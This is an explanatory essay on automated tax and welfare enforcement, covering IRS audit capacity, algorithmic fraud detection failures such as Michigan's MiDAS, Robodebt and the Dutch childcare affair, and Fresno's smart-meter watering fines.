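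Cuts alone don't explain the decline in partnership audits, which fell by two-thirds in 2024, when the enforcement staff was at its largest. TIGTA attributed the drop to a reorganization, staff moves and training delays as well as the later cuts. The IRS could hire thousands of people in a year, but it evidently couldn't train them to audit partnerships that quickly.

This may also explain why the recovery in staff numbers has made little difference. The IRS hired more than 4,000 people in 2026, but its headcount stayed about the same (Heckman, 2026, *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce*). TIGTA found that the total is in line with historical levels but that many experienced employees have left (Heckman, 2026, *IRS workforce issues prominent among watchdog’s FY27 priorities*).

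NPR's *The IRS slashed its staff. One result?* (2026) reports that Frank Bisignano, the agency's chief executive, wants an "AI-first IRS" and told lawmakers that technology helps it target audits more efficiently. Treasury officials told Reuters that enforcement revenue rose 12% in the first five months of fiscal 2026. But collection makes up 87% of enforcement revenue, so the total could rise while audits continued to fall. The IRS may also be targeting audits better, but it can't show this without the tests that TIGTA asked for.

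So far AI has not widened auditing in the United States. Audits might have fallen further without it, but nobody can observe what would have happened. The staff shortage has also held back the use of AI. An IRS research official told GAO that the agency might not deploy a model for ranking returns, because the program might no longer have the staff to conduct the audits. Officials also warned that fewer audits would leave them with less data for training and updating their models.

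### When flags outnumber staff

A small tax office shows why a better detector can accomplish little. Its ten examiners each close 250 cases a year, or 2,500 in total. Its old software flags 2,000 returns a year, so the examiners work through them all. Each return yields $3,000 on average, and the office recovers $6 million.

New software flags 20,000 returns, the same 2,000 as before plus 18,000 others. One in ten of the additional returns is worth $10,000, and there is nothing wrong with the rest.

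| | Flags opened | Tax recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Old software | 2,000 of 2,000 | $6.0 million |
| New software, cases taken in order of arrival | 2,500 of 20,000 | $3.0 million |
| New software, most valuable cases first | 2,500 of 20,000 | $20.1 million |
| New software and 80 examiners | 20,000 of 20,000 | $24.0 million |

If the examiners take cases in order of arrival, the office recovers half as much as before, because weak cases take up time that would have gone to good ones. The backlog grows by 17,500 cases a year. A flag raised five months after the switch would wait about three years, which is roughly how long the IRS normally has to assess more tax after someone files. For every later flag, that time limit would run out before anyone opened the case.

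If the software can also rank the cases perfectly, the same ten examiners recover more than three times as much as before. The office then gets about 78% of the possible gain from better detection without hiring anyone, though it never opens seven out of eight flagged cases. Real rankings fall between these two rows, and the IRS doesn't know where its own fall. Taxpayers who noticed the queue would have more reason to cheat, as formal models of congested enforcement describe.

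The office could also have software write to all 20,000 people and bill anyone who doesn't answer. If 30% replied, the examiners would have 6,000 replies, more than twice what they can read in a year. The software would bill the other 14,000 people, and since at most 3,800 of the flagged returns have anything wrong with them, at least 10,200 of those bills would be mistakes. The office's books would still show a large rise in assessments. Australia's automated welfare debts went wrong in much the same way.

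The IRS has had a similar but milder backlog in its ordinary paperwork. TIGTA reported that backlogs in the agency's main return-processing programs grew by about 33% in the year to December 2025, and attributed the growth to staff reductions and a government shutdown.

### Letters to low-income claimants

An agency short of expert staff can keep up its number of audits by choosing cases that don't need experts. The standard example is the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which pays low-income workers, mostly parents, through the tax system. A claim often depends on whether a child lived with the claimant for more than half the year. The IRS can hold back the credit and ask by letter for proof. The claimant then has to find school or medical records, and if none arrive, the IRS denies the claim. According to ProPublica, the IRS told Congress in 2019 that these letter audits were the most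 efficient use of its limited staff and that each took a junior employee about five hours.

At an assumed $50 an hour, a five-hour audit by letter costs $250. The average in-person audit cost $6,418, including appeals and collection, according to NBER's *Comparative Returns on IRS Audits by Income Groups*. The IRS could therefore conduct about 26 audits by letter for the cost of one in person. As in the expense example, software can make the search for suspect returns almost free without changing either figure much, so it helps most in cases where follow-up was already cheap.

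A paper released in January 2023 brought the racial disparity in audits to light. A later version, *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024), found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The difference was 0.81 to 1.24 percentage points, according to Procedurally Taxing's *Racial Disparities in IRS Audits*. These figures imply that the IRS audited about 1.2% to 1.6% of Black taxpayers and 0.3% to 0.4% of others.

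The IRS doesn't record race, so its selection rules could not have used it directly, and the researchers had to estimate the probability that each taxpayer was Black from the person's name and neighborhood. They had data on 148 million returns and 780,000 audits, mostly for 2014, according to the Star Tribune's *Black Americans are much more likely to face tax audits, study finds*. They calculated the gap in audit rates in two ways, one of which should understate it and the other overstate it, so the result is a range, and even the low end is large. They checked the assumptions behind this approach against voter records that list race.

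Much of the gap came from the EITC. Nonprofit Quarterly's *Looking for Tax Money in All the Wrong Places* reports that Black taxpayers made 21% of EITC claims but faced 43% of EITC audits, so a Black claimant was about 2.8 times as likely to be audited as another claimant. Income differences alone can't explain that, because everyone in the comparison had claimed the same credit.

Elzayn and colleagues traced the gap among claimants largely to the IRS's decision to prioritize overclaimed credits over other kinds of underreported tax. They simulated a rule that audited the same number of EITC claimants but looked for the largest total amount of underreported tax. This rule selected fewer Black taxpayers, and its audits dealt less with children and more with business income. The audits also found more unpaid tax, but each one cost more, so an agency that wants to save staff time has a reason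 to prefer the unequal rule.

The IRS had reasons for its priority besides convenience. It estimates that more than a quarter of EITC payments in recent years were improper, and the law requires agencies to reduce such payments. It is also hard to recover a credit already paid to someone with little money, which is a reason to check claims before paying them. These are good arguments for auditing some claims, but they do less to justify concentrating on questions about children when misreported business income accounts for more unpaid tax among the same claimants.

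Daniel Werfel, then the IRS commissioner, confirmed to the Senate in May 2023 that the agency's early research supported the finding. That September he announced that the IRS would substantially reduce letter audits of the EITC and some other credits from fiscal 2024, and would test changes to how it selected claims. TIGTA's figures show that new audits of people with incomes of $400,000 or less fell in both of the next two years, which is consistent with his announcement, though the pause in 2025 must explain part of the second fall. Reducing the number of audits narrows the gap between the two groups in percentage points, but the ratio of their audit rates stays the same unless the IRS also changes whom it selects.

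### Revenue per audit dollar

Whether cheap audits are good value depends on how much revenue they bring in. In *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution*, Boning, Hendren and colleagues (2023) estimated that each extra dollar spent on audits yields more than $12 when the people audited are in the top 10% by income, and $5 when they are below the median.

The study began with in-person audits of returns for 2010 to 2014, using the agency's internal accounts to work out what each audit cost. The average audit brought in $14,283 at first, or about $2.20 per dollar spent. Audits of people between the 99th and 99.9th percentiles of income brought in $3.20 per dollar, even though they require higher-paid staff (Harvard Gazette, 2023).

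The average return on audits can mislead, because the next audit may be worse value than the ones an agency already does. Boning and colleagues tested this using the 40% reduction in audits over those years. The audits that the IRS gave up would have raised about as much as the others. They would also have cost less, since the agency had already paid for its overheads, so they would have been better value than the average audit.

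The last step measured how audits change later tax returns by comparing taxpayers the IRS audited at random with similar people it didn't audit. The extra tax in later years came to at least three times the initial revenue. Adding three times the initial $3.20 gives a total of $12.80, close to the headline figure. By the same reasoning, audits of people below the median would initially have brought in only about $1.25 per dollar.

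Most of the $12 depends on the estimate of later behavior, but even without it, audits of the highest earners return about three to one. The study covers only in-person audits, so it doesn't show whether letter audits of EITC claimants raise more than they cost. It does suggest that dismissing experienced auditors loses money. The US government spent $7.2 billion on tax enforcement in fiscal 2025 and expected to spend $5.1 billion in 2026. If the lost audits resembled those of 2010 to 2014, the forgone tax would be several times the saving.

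### Undeclared swimming pools

Tax authorities sometimes use software to check things they had rarely checked before. Property owners in France must declare a built-in swimming pool when they build it and pay property tax on it, about €200 a year for an ordinary pool. Inspectors rarely visited back gardens to look for undeclared pools. In 2021 the French tax authority began testing software, developed by Capgemini and Google, that searches aerial photographs for pools and compares them with the property register.

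In nine of the country's roughly 100 departments, the trial found more than 20,000 undeclared pools and brought in about €10 million by August 2022, about €500 per pool. The authority then extended the system to the rest of mainland France. By 2023 it had found about 140,000 pools, worth about €40 million in extra tax, against a reported cost in the tens of millions.

Early in the trial, the press reported an error rate of about 30% for the software, which mistook solar panels for pools. It isn't clear whether that figure included false flags, missed pools or both. If all the errors were false flags, and checking each flagged photograph took €2 of an official's time, the checks would cost less than €3 per real pool, a trivial amount next to a tax bill that recurs every year. Officials checked the flags before the authority billed anyone, and the mistakes were easy to see.

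Nearly every later step also took little work. The register already listed the owner, the question had a factual answer, and the authority could add the amount to a property tax bill it was already sending. A partnership's tax return has none of these features. The authority also wanted to find undeclared extensions and verandas, which are harder to identify because trees hide them and a photograph can't show whether a roof covers a living room or a shed.

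Tax investigators were looking for undeclared pools before software could do it for them. In 2010 The New York Times reported that 324 people in the wealthy northern suburbs of Athens had declared a pool, and that investigators studying satellite photographs counted 16,974 pools. Cheap image recognition made it practical to extend this kind of check from a few suburbs to a whole country.

### Britain and Australia

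The British tax authority, HMRC, has used a system called Connect since about 2010 to link tax returns with bank, property and other records. In August 2025 it confirmed that it also uses AI to search suspects' social media posts, but said it does so only in criminal investigations. HMRC estimates that its compliance work collected or protected £48 billion in tax in 2024–25, up from £41.8 billion the year before. That total includes losses HMRC believes it prevented, so it is not comparable with American audit revenue, and HMRC has not separated out what AI contributed.

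Britain has hired people at the same time. The government's 2025 spending plans funded 5,500 more compliance staff and 2,400 more debt collectors. The government evidently expects better detection to create work for them, whereas the IRS increased its use of AI while its investigators were leaving.

Australia's tax office had 43 AI models in use in May 2024, according to a February 2025 review by the national auditor. The office had not completed its required data ethics assessments for 74% of them. The auditor judged the office's arrangements for monitoring the models only partly effective, a weakness similar to the one TIGTA found at the IRS.

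The Australian tax office also avoids some follow-up by prompting people to check their claims before they submit an online return. The prompt appears when someone claims much more in work expenses than people with similar jobs and incomes. If they lower the claim at that point, the office doesn't need anyone to pursue it.

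## Fraud detection and false accusations

A taxpayer with a genuine claim can quickly dismiss the Australian tax office's prompt, but a person accused of fraud may lose an income at once and spend months getting it back. How often this happens to innocent people depends partly on how accurate the software is and partly on how many of the people it checks have done anything wrong.

### Why rare wrongdoing means more false flags

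The software in the expense example catches 80% of wrong claims and wrongly flags 2% of correct ones. Here is how it does on a thousand claims from each of three groups.

| Share of claims that are wrong | Wrong claims flagged | Good claims flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 160 | 16 | 91% |
| 2% | 16 | 19.6 | 45% |
| 0.2% | 1.6 | 20 | 7% |

The software is equally good in every row. Correct flags fall in proportion to the number of wrong claims. False flags rise slightly because there are more good claims to flag by mistake. A thousand claims include 980 good ones when 2% are wrong and 998 when 0.2% are.

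As checks get cheaper, a department extends them to claims it has less reason to distrust, so its average precision falls even if the software stays the same. To restore precision to 45% in the bottom row, the software would have to wrongly flag only 0.2% of good claims instead of 2%. A second model could roughly achieve this by removing nine in ten of the false flags, provided it didn't also discard correct ones.

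### Who pays for the mistakes

If a false accusation costs an innocent employee $30 in time and worry, the 19.6 false flags in the middle row cost employees $588. The 16 correct flags recover less than that if the average claim is below about $37.

The department doesn't pay the $588. If it acts on flags without having anyone confirm them, it profits from checking any claim above about $0.63. For claims between $0.63 and $37, the checks cost its own staff more than they bring in, but the department still gains. The $38 taxi claim is just above that range.

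The $0.63 figure is based on the department eventually paying the good claims it refused. If it never pays them, it would profit from any claim above $0.50 even if every claim were good, because it would refuse 20 good claims in every thousand.

Even $37 is too low a threshold if the question is whether society gains. When the company refuses $38 for an invented taxi ride, most of that is a transfer from the employee to the company. Society gains only whatever extra good the money does with its rightful owner, plus the benefit of any cheating the check discourages. If that came to a fifth of the sum recovered (an illustrative figure), the checks would do more good than harm only for claims above roughly $180.

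Stigler objected to Becker's practice of counting what offenders gain. On that view a cheat's loss shouldn't count either, so there should be no discount and the whole $38 is a gain. That seems reasonable for invented taxi rides but less convincing for honest mistakes, which the software also flags.

### Michigan

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency launched MiDAS, a $47 million system that compared what claimants had told the agency with what their employers reported. When the two differed, the system sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer used. The agency treated anyone who didn't reply within ten days as having committed fraud. Because employers reported pay by the quarter, the system could also spread a quarter's wages evenly over its weeks, so someone who worked in January and claimed benefits in March could appear to have hidden earnings.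 The penalty was up to four times the disputed sum, plus interest.

MiDAS followed fixed rules written by people and was not AI in the sense of a model that learns from data. It flagged 53,633 cases as fraud in under two years, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The state rechecked the cases that the software had decided alone and found that about 20,000 of the accusations, or 93%, were wrong. That is a precision of 7%, the same as in the bottom row of the table, but the rarity of fraud can't be the whole explanation, because the agency was counting unanswered questionnaires as fraud. Some of the wrongly accused people may still have been overpaid because of an honest mistake.

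Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that the state auditor found almost the same figure, 92%, in cases that people had appealed. Appeals are weaker evidence, since people with good cases are more likely to appeal. Human involvement seems to have helped somewhat. Government Technology reported a lower but still significant error rate among about 28,000 further findings in which staff had played some part.

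The agency had little financial reason to notice the false accusations. Its contingency fund, which consisted mostly of fraud fines, grew from $3.1 million to $155 million in about five years, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Michigan eventually made employees review each finding. Michigan Public's *State falsely penalizes thousands for unemployment benefits fraud* (2017) reported that the agency had moved away from the automated system and reassigned its director. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action.

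### Australia

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, was simpler still. It divided the annual earnings in each claimant's tax records by 26 and compared the result with the fortnightly earnings the claimant had reported to the welfare agency.

A student might earn A$1,600 a fortnight from July to December, then study and claim benefits from January to June. The student's annual income is A$20,800, an average of A$800 a fortnight. The student correctly reports earning nothing while on benefits, but averaging makes it look as if they hid A$800 in each of 13 fortnights, or A$10,400 altogether. An expert who wrote a report on the scheme called the practice "completely flawed" on Austaxpolicy, a tax policy blog, because it assumed that people on benefits had steady earnings all year.

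Before Robodebt, staff had used averaging to find cases worth investigating and had then sought better evidence, for example from employers. Under Robodebt, the agency stopped seeking that evidence and told claimants to find it themselves, sometimes for jobs they had left years before. In late 2016 the system was sending about 20,000 letters a week, roughly as many as the agency had previously sent in a year.

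Robodebt raised an estimated A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, according to *Accountability and justice*, a paper calling for a public inquiry. About 381,000 of them paid back almost A$752 million, often after private debt collectors contacted them. The scheme has no error rate comparable to Michigan's. Some claimants had probably been paid too much, but average income can't show who they were or how much they owed. The Federal Court therefore found in 2019 that the scheme was unlawful.

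Individual claimants had been winning challenges to averaging for years. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that a tribunal repeatedly ruled against the practice while the scheme continued. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recorded that the government cancelled the debts in 2020 and settled a class action. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

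### The Netherlands

Of the three cases, only the Dutch childcare benefits affair involved machine learning. From 2013 the tax authority, which also pays childcare allowance, used a model to give applications a risk score, and officials examined those with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the model as having "self-learning elements". NL Times' *People with low incomes under extra scrutiny at Tax Service* (2021) reports that the model gave people with low incomes higher scores, presumably in part because poorer families received larger allowances and so had more to repay if something was wrong. Amnesty also found that the model used nationality as a risk factor.

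When the system selected parents, the authority stopped their payments while it investigated. Under its all-or-nothing rule, a family could have to repay a whole year's allowance, sometimes tens of thousands of euros, because of a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. Officials had to show that their methods recovered enough money to cover their cost, which gave them a reason to find fraud.

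More than 20,000 parents in the Netherlands were wrongly labelled fraudsters, and a disproportionate number had an immigrant background. *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe*, a Politico article republished by Against Child Trafficking, reports that tens of thousands of families fell into poverty and more than a thousand children went into foster care. The Dutch government resigned in January 2021 and promised each wronged parent at least €30,000.

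It is hard to say how much of this harm the model caused. Human fraud teams also stopped payments to whole groups of parents because they suspected the parents' childcare agency, and the all-or-nothing rule would have ruined families whether staff or the model had selected them. A better model would have accused fewer innocent people, but the rule would have remained in place.

### Making the accused disprove it

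In all three countries, the accused had to prove their innocence. Claimants in Michigan had to answer a questionnaire that many never saw, Australians had to find old payslips, and Dutch parents had to supply documents, often without learning which ones were missing.

When staff confirm each flag, the reviewing organization pays for the time they spend on false ones. Making the accused disprove flags removes most of its financial reason to avoid errors. The checking still has to be done, but by people who are worse at it because they don't have the records.

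Because an unanswered accusation counts as confirmed fraud, a system that sends its letters to the wrong addresses will look more successful than one whose letters reach the people accused.

Two of these three systems are primitive by today's standards. More capable models could make the same mistake on a larger scale, or make it cheap to look for evidence in a person's favor before accusing them. In Robodebt, that would have meant checking which weeks the person worked.

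### Amsterdam tries to build a fair model

Amsterdam tried to fix how the software chose people. Its welfare department developed Smart Check, a model that used 15 pieces of information to decide which benefit applications needed investigation. The city's case for it, published in the Dutch government's algorithm register, was that the model picked applications to investigate better than a staff member did and treated groups more equally on almost every sensitive characteristic.

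An early version of Amsterdam's Smart Check model wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than others. The developers largely removed the gap by adjusting the weight of past cases in the training data. But when the city tried it on live applications, the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often, and it did no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved a closer look. The city abandoned it in 2023, after spending about €500,000.

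A joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw made this public in 2025. The city had given the reporters several versions of the model and data on how it scored real applicants.

Part of Amsterdam's difficulty is mathematical. Suppose that 4% of applications in one group are wrong and 2% in another, and that the software catches 80% of wrong applications and flags 2% of good ones in both. Innocent people in both groups are equally likely to be accused, but 63% of flags are correct in the first group and 45% in the second. Making flags equally reliable while still catching the same share of wrong applications would require flagging innocent people at different rates in the two groups. Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician, proved in 2017 that when the underlying rates differ, no imperfect detector can equalize the rate of false accusations, the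 rate of missed cases and the share of flags that are correct, so a city has to choose which kind of fairness it wants.

Amsterdam's tests found bias in its fraud model, but Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its own model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias. Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model* reported that Sweden's welfare agency withdrew a fraud model after journalists and then the data protection authority investigated it.

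### Child benefit and airline records

Britain has since provided the best measurements of a scheme of this kind, in the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026). HMRC pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families and estimates that it loses 2% of the spending to fraud and error. One common cause is families who move abroad without reporting it. To find them, HMRC compared its claimants with airline records held by the Home Office and asked people who seemed to have left to prove that they lived in Britain. The matching uses simple rules and no AI.

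In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff first checked payroll records for signs that the person still had a job in Britain, and this check removed 12% of the matches. Of the matches HMRC investigated, 54% were ineligible claims. HMRC estimated that it had prevented about £15 million of wrong payments.

HMRC couldn't get the experienced staff it had planned on for the full launch in August 2025. It used temporary workers, decided the payroll check was too complicated for them, and moved it to the end of the process. As in the pilot, it stopped each family's payments before asking any questions. For trips to most European countries, it then sent a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions.

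HMRC was relying on booking records to show departures. One flagged family had turned back at the gate because their child had a seizure. Others had flown out of Northern Ireland and come home through the Republic. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* reports that about 13,700 of 23,800 families wrongly lost their payments. The National Audit Office put the share of claims confirmed as ineligible at 38%, down from 54%. HMRC attributes the fall to its later decision to let people confirm their eligibility by phone. If so, some ineligible claimants may have been wrongly cleared.

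A precision of 38% is decent for a detector. Far fewer than 38% of all claimants can be living abroad, so the travel data narrowed the search a great deal. The harm came from stopping payments before checking the flagged cases.

HMRC estimates that this first round will save £60 million and that the whole program will return £14 for every £1 spent. At that ratio, the first round cost about £4 million. If only a fifth of the £60 million is a real gain to society, about £8 million remains after that cost, or roughly £560 for each family that wrongly lost its payments. Child benefit for one child was about £26 a week, so £560 would compensate a family that waited two months and got its money back, but not one that fell behind on the rent. The scheme was probably worth having even in its worst months, but the failures in those months were not excusable, because the payroll check would have spared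 many of these families.

HMRC also made a fair argument for targeted checks in its own assessment. The alternative is to ask everyone to reconfirm their eligibility from time to time. If that took each of 6.9 million families 20 minutes, the total would be 2.3 million hours. Even if each of the 13,700 wrongly flagged families spent 20 hours clearing its name, the total would be 274,000 hours. Targeting takes less of the public's time overall, but all of that time falls on a few people.

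HMRC restarted the scheme in March 2026. It checks payroll records first and gives people a month to reply before it stops any payment. It opened 50 cases a week at first, then 100. At that rate, it would need more than four years to open as many cases as it did between August and October 2025.

### Checking claimants' bank accounts

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays most other British benefits, is starting a much larger scheme. A 2025 law lets it require banks to search accounts that receive Universal Credit, Pension Credit, or Employment and Support Allowance, along with the account holder's other accounts at the same bank. Under its *Code of Practice on Eligibility Verification Notices* (2026), DWP sends the bank a test, such as savings above £16,000, the limit for Universal Credit. The bank returns the names and account details of everyone who meets it. DWP can't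 name individuals to the bank or ask for their transactions, and it can't change anyone's benefit on this information alone.

The case for the checks looks strong. DWP overpaid £9.5 billion in 2024–25, and undeclared savings have been one of the main causes. DWP's *Third Party Data Gathering* (2023), which assessed an earlier version of the plan, compares employees and self-employed people on Universal Credit. Overpayments due to wrong earnings were 0% of spending among employees, whose wages HMRC reports to DWP automatically, while overpayments due to wrong income were 20% among the self-employed, who report their own income. The groups differ in other ways, but hardly enough to explain that gap. Automatic wage data also helps claimants who made an honest mistake, because it prevents debts from building up.

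Savings are harder to judge than wages. When a bank tested the idea in 2015, about 24,000 of its 541,000 customers on older benefits (4.5%) appeared to be over the savings limit. Some may have been within the rules, because the money came from a recent house sale or an injury payment, which people can keep for a while, or because the account belonged to a relative who manages the claimant's affairs. The code lists reducing false positives among the aims of a trial period with a few banks, so DWP doesn't yet know what share of flagged claimants have broken the rules.

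The savings are also forecasts rather than measurements. A minister told MPs that the bank checks would save about £950 million over the forecast period, according to Parallel Parliament's *Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Bill (Second sitting) Debate* (2025). The 2023 assessment estimated a ten-year benefit of £2.93 billion and a cost of £360 million, counting every pound saved in welfare payments as a full pound of gain. If each pound saved is worth only 20 pence to society, the benefit falls to £586 million. That still exceeds the £360 million cost, before counting the banks' costs and the harm to people flagged by mistake.

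*Written Evidence*, from the legal charity Public Law Project, argued that the checks could seriously harm people whom DWP wrongly identifies, and that disabled people would bear a disproportionate share of that harm. *Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Bill* (2025), from the Regulatory Policy Committee, an independent watchdog, accepted most of the government's analysis but found too little on what happens to the poorest people when DWP reclaims money paid in error. That question has become more pressing because, since June 2026, DWP has been able to take debts straight from a person's bank account without a court order, as New Law Journal's *New debt enforcement powers introduced* (2026) reported.

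Political support may be weakening. Lynch (2026), in *Plans to allow DWP to snoop on benefit claimant bank accounts scrapped*, reported on November 9 that the chancellor, John Healey, had dropped a plan to let officials see the savings of people applying for Universal Credit. It is unclear whether this affects the bank checks. The same day, a minister said in a reply published in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) that the checks were still in their trial phase, with all three benefits in scope.

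### Declined card payments

Most people flagged by a fraud detector were trying to buy something. Banks have scored card payments with neural networks since the early 1990s, and they decline a payment at the checkout if its score is bad enough.

Card fraud is rare, accounting for about seven cents of every $100 spent on cards worldwide. If the same proportion of payments were fraudulent, 100,000 payments would include 70 frauds. The expense software would catch 56 of them but also stop about 2,000 legitimate payments, so fewer than 3% of the payments it stopped would be fraudulent.

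*Solving the False Positives Problem in Fraud Prediction* (Roy Wedge and colleagues, 2018) cites an estimate that one in five payments flagged as fraud is fraudulent. To achieve that rate while catching 80% of frauds, a bank can wrongly flag only about 0.2% of good payments. The paper also cites an estimate that one customer in six had a valid payment declined in the previous year. In its test on 1.85 million payments from a large bank, giving a model more information about each customer's habits cut false positives by 54%, so better software can reduce both the harm and the cost of false positives.

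UK Finance, the banking industry's trade body, said that British banks stopped £1.45 billion of unauthorized fraud in 2024, or 67 pence of every pound that criminals tried to steal. That total may include some genuine payments that banks blocked and customers never followed up.

If a bank must absorb the loss from fraud, letting a fraudulent $100 payment through costs it $100, while declining a genuine one costs it a fee of perhaps $2. On those sums alone, it should refuse any payment with more than about a 2% chance of being fraudulent, even though 49 in 50 customers at that threshold would be honest. Banks decline far fewer payments than this because someone whose card keeps failing will use another one. People on benefits don't have this protection, since they can't take their claims to a different government.

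The bank's mistakes are also much easier to correct. It sends a text asking whether the purchase was genuine, the customer replies, and the second attempt goes through. If clearing your name took 50 cents' worth of your time instead of $30, the point at which checks in the expense example recover more than the harm they do would fall from $37 to about $0.61, almost exactly where the department itself starts to profit. To get the same result by improving the software, the department would have to cut its false flags by a factor of 60.

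## How people respond when detection becomes near certain

In the expense example so far, employees file the same claims however closely the department checks them. In practice, some would surely stop padding their claims, others would complain about the software, and a few would work out what it misses. These responses are hard to measure because reviewers tend to look hardest where they already expect trouble, so the people they watch closely already differ from everyone else. One Californian city avoided that problem by choosing at random which households to watch.

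### Fresno's water meters

Since the mid-1990s, Fresno has allowed summer lawn watering on only three nights a week. Five part-time inspectors enforced the limit and issued 3,113 fines in 2016. By 2013 the city had installed smart meters at all 114,508 of its single-family homes. The meters send a reading every 15 minutes, but the city used them only for billing and finding leaks.

Browne, Gazze and colleagues (2023), in *Man vs. Machine*, used the meter records to measure how many violations the inspectors had missed. They counted a violation whenever a household used more than 300 gallons in an hour when watering was banned. The city later used the same threshold to presume that water was going outdoors. In the summer of 2016, 68% of households had at least one violation. The inspectors penalized 0.4% of the violations.

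The researchers and the city then ran an experiment from July to September 2018, randomly assigning households to 12 groups. In three groups, inspectors kept looking for violations as before. In the other nine, the city used meter readings to penalize households that used more than 300, 500 or 700 gallons an hour, depending on the group. Under each method, some groups faced the normal fines, some faced fines half as large and some faced fines a quarter as large. Normally, a household got a warning in the first month with a violation, a $50 fine in the second and a $100 fine in the third. The average summer water bill was about $79 a month. The group with inspectors and normal fines contained 45% of the households, and each of the others contained 5%. A letter told every household in advance which rules it faced.

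Because assignment was random, later differences between the groups should be due almost entirely to the enforcement. The table compares the normal system with the average of the nine metered groups, across 88,904 households.

| | Inspectors | Smart meters |
|---|---|---|
| Households warned during the summer | 2% | 36% |
| Households fined during the summer | 0.1% | 14% |
| Violations per household per month | 3.7 | 3.1 |
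| Households with a violation in a given month | 51% | 47% |
| Households that complained in a given month | 0.12% | 0.92% |

Watering violations fell by 17% and water use by about 3%. Households didn't make up for the saving by watering more on permitted nights. The reduction in water use grew from 1.5% in July, before any fines had gone out, to about 4% in September, and some of it lasted into the autumn. Most of the saving seems to have come from the nearly 64% of households that never triggered a notice, which suggests that the threat of detection, as well as the penalties, changed behavior.

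Still, the response looks small next to the change in enforcement. The chance of a penalty for a violation rose from one in 250 to near certainty for anyone over the limit. The share of households fined rose about 140-fold, while violations fell by a sixth. Nearly half of the metered households still went over 300 gallons in a typical month.

Part of the explanation may be that residents knew the pilot was short. Few people would buy a new sprinkler timer or dig up a lawn for a three-month trial, and many had presumably set their sprinklers at the start of the summer and forgotten about them. A permanent program might have had a larger effect. The strictest version of the pilot, with a 300-gallon limit and full fines, cut water use by 6.3%.

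Households facing a quarter of the normal fines saved about as much water as those facing the full amount. Water use also dropped soon after a notice went out, before the fine reached the bill. This is odd if people were weighing the fine against the benefit of a green lawn, as in Becker's model, but it makes sense if many of them hadn't known they were breaking the rule.

### Why the city gave up

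Complaints rose far more than compliance did. Browne and colleagues put the increase at 1,102%, although the rates in their main results work out to about 640%, from 12 complaining households per 10,000 each month to 92. The city wasn't ready for the calls, and in August it suspended all penalties for 12 days so that its staff could catch up.

Some callers' objections were reasonable. The meters can't distinguish lawn watering from other uses, so detection was near perfect only for breaches of the limit, which was a proxy for the actual rule. Of 1,370 complaints and disputes, 176 concerned filling or draining a pool, pond or home spa. Other callers blamed leaks, gardeners or stolen water.

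The number of notices doesn't fully explain the anger. Among households that received a warning, those caught by a meter were about 50% more likely to call the city than those caught by an inspector. *Enforcement and Deterrence with Certain Detection* (Browne, Gazze and colleagues, 2022), an earlier presentation of the results, raises the possibility that people felt watched by "Big Brother". Some council members expressed the same worry.

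Fewer than 1% of metered households complained in any month, and wealthy households and heavy water users complained more than others. The city apparently changed its policy because of these complaints. It suspended all fines the day after the pilot ended. In April 2019 the council voted unanimously to halve the maximum fine to $100, allow more hours of watering, raise the limit to 400 gallons an hour and bar fines based on meter readings, so enforcement went back to Fresno's inspectors.

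Other governments have had more success with constant monitoring. Axbard and Deng found in *Informed Enforcement* that after China installed air pollution monitors, local officials took more enforcement action against firms and targeted it better, and pollution fell. Officials with performance incentives accounted for these effects. A Fresno council member had the opposite incentive, because the people paying the fines were also voters.

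### Penalties written for rare enforcement

When the city caught one violation in 250, a $50 fine cost a household an average of 20 cents per violation. When it catches every violation, the average is $50, so a rule written for inspectors becomes 250 times harsher without a vote. By Stigler's arithmetic, a 20-cent fine for every violation would deter as much as the $50 fine did when one in 250 was caught. Fresno limited the increase by penalizing only one violation per household each month and starting with a warning, but the share of households it fined still rose from one in a thousand to one in seven.

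Lawmakers set many penalties on the assumption that most offenders would escape, so those penalties are larger than deterrence requires when detection is near certain. Michigan could demand repayment of the disputed benefit plus a penalty of up to four times that amount. The total, five times the benefit, is enough to deter someone who cares only about the expected gain if the state catches one cheat in five. If the state caught every cheat, repayment alone would remove the gain, and a small additional penalty would be enough to deter.

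Rules can be as badly calibrated as fines. A council can write a broad ban on summer watering if it trusts inspectors to ignore a family filling a paddling pool. Browne and colleagues warn that automation may make policies "designed for low-tech enforcement" inappropriate. In *Perfect Lawmaking and Perfect Legal Compliance* (2026), the legal philosopher Klaus Günther discusses the loss of discretion at greater length. He argues that people who follow rules automatically may lose the habit of judging them, and cites the scholar Mulligan's argument that perfect enforcement makes it harder to build support for changing a bad law.

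In Fresno the opposite happened. The watering rule stayed in force for about two decades while most households broke it, but the council relaxed it within a year of near-perfect enforcement. Günther, however, is thinking mainly of technology that makes violations impossible, such as a car that won't exceed the speed limit, where drivers get no fines to complain about. Fresno's violators could also phone their council member and expect to be heard. Australians who received Robodebt letters complained too, but that scheme ran for four years.

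Certain detection can also make enforcement fairer. When inspectors catch only one violation in 250, their choice of which streets to drive down affects who is punished, whereas a meter applies the same limit to every house. Penalties can also be small when they are certain, which matters because $50 is a much greater burden for some households than for others.

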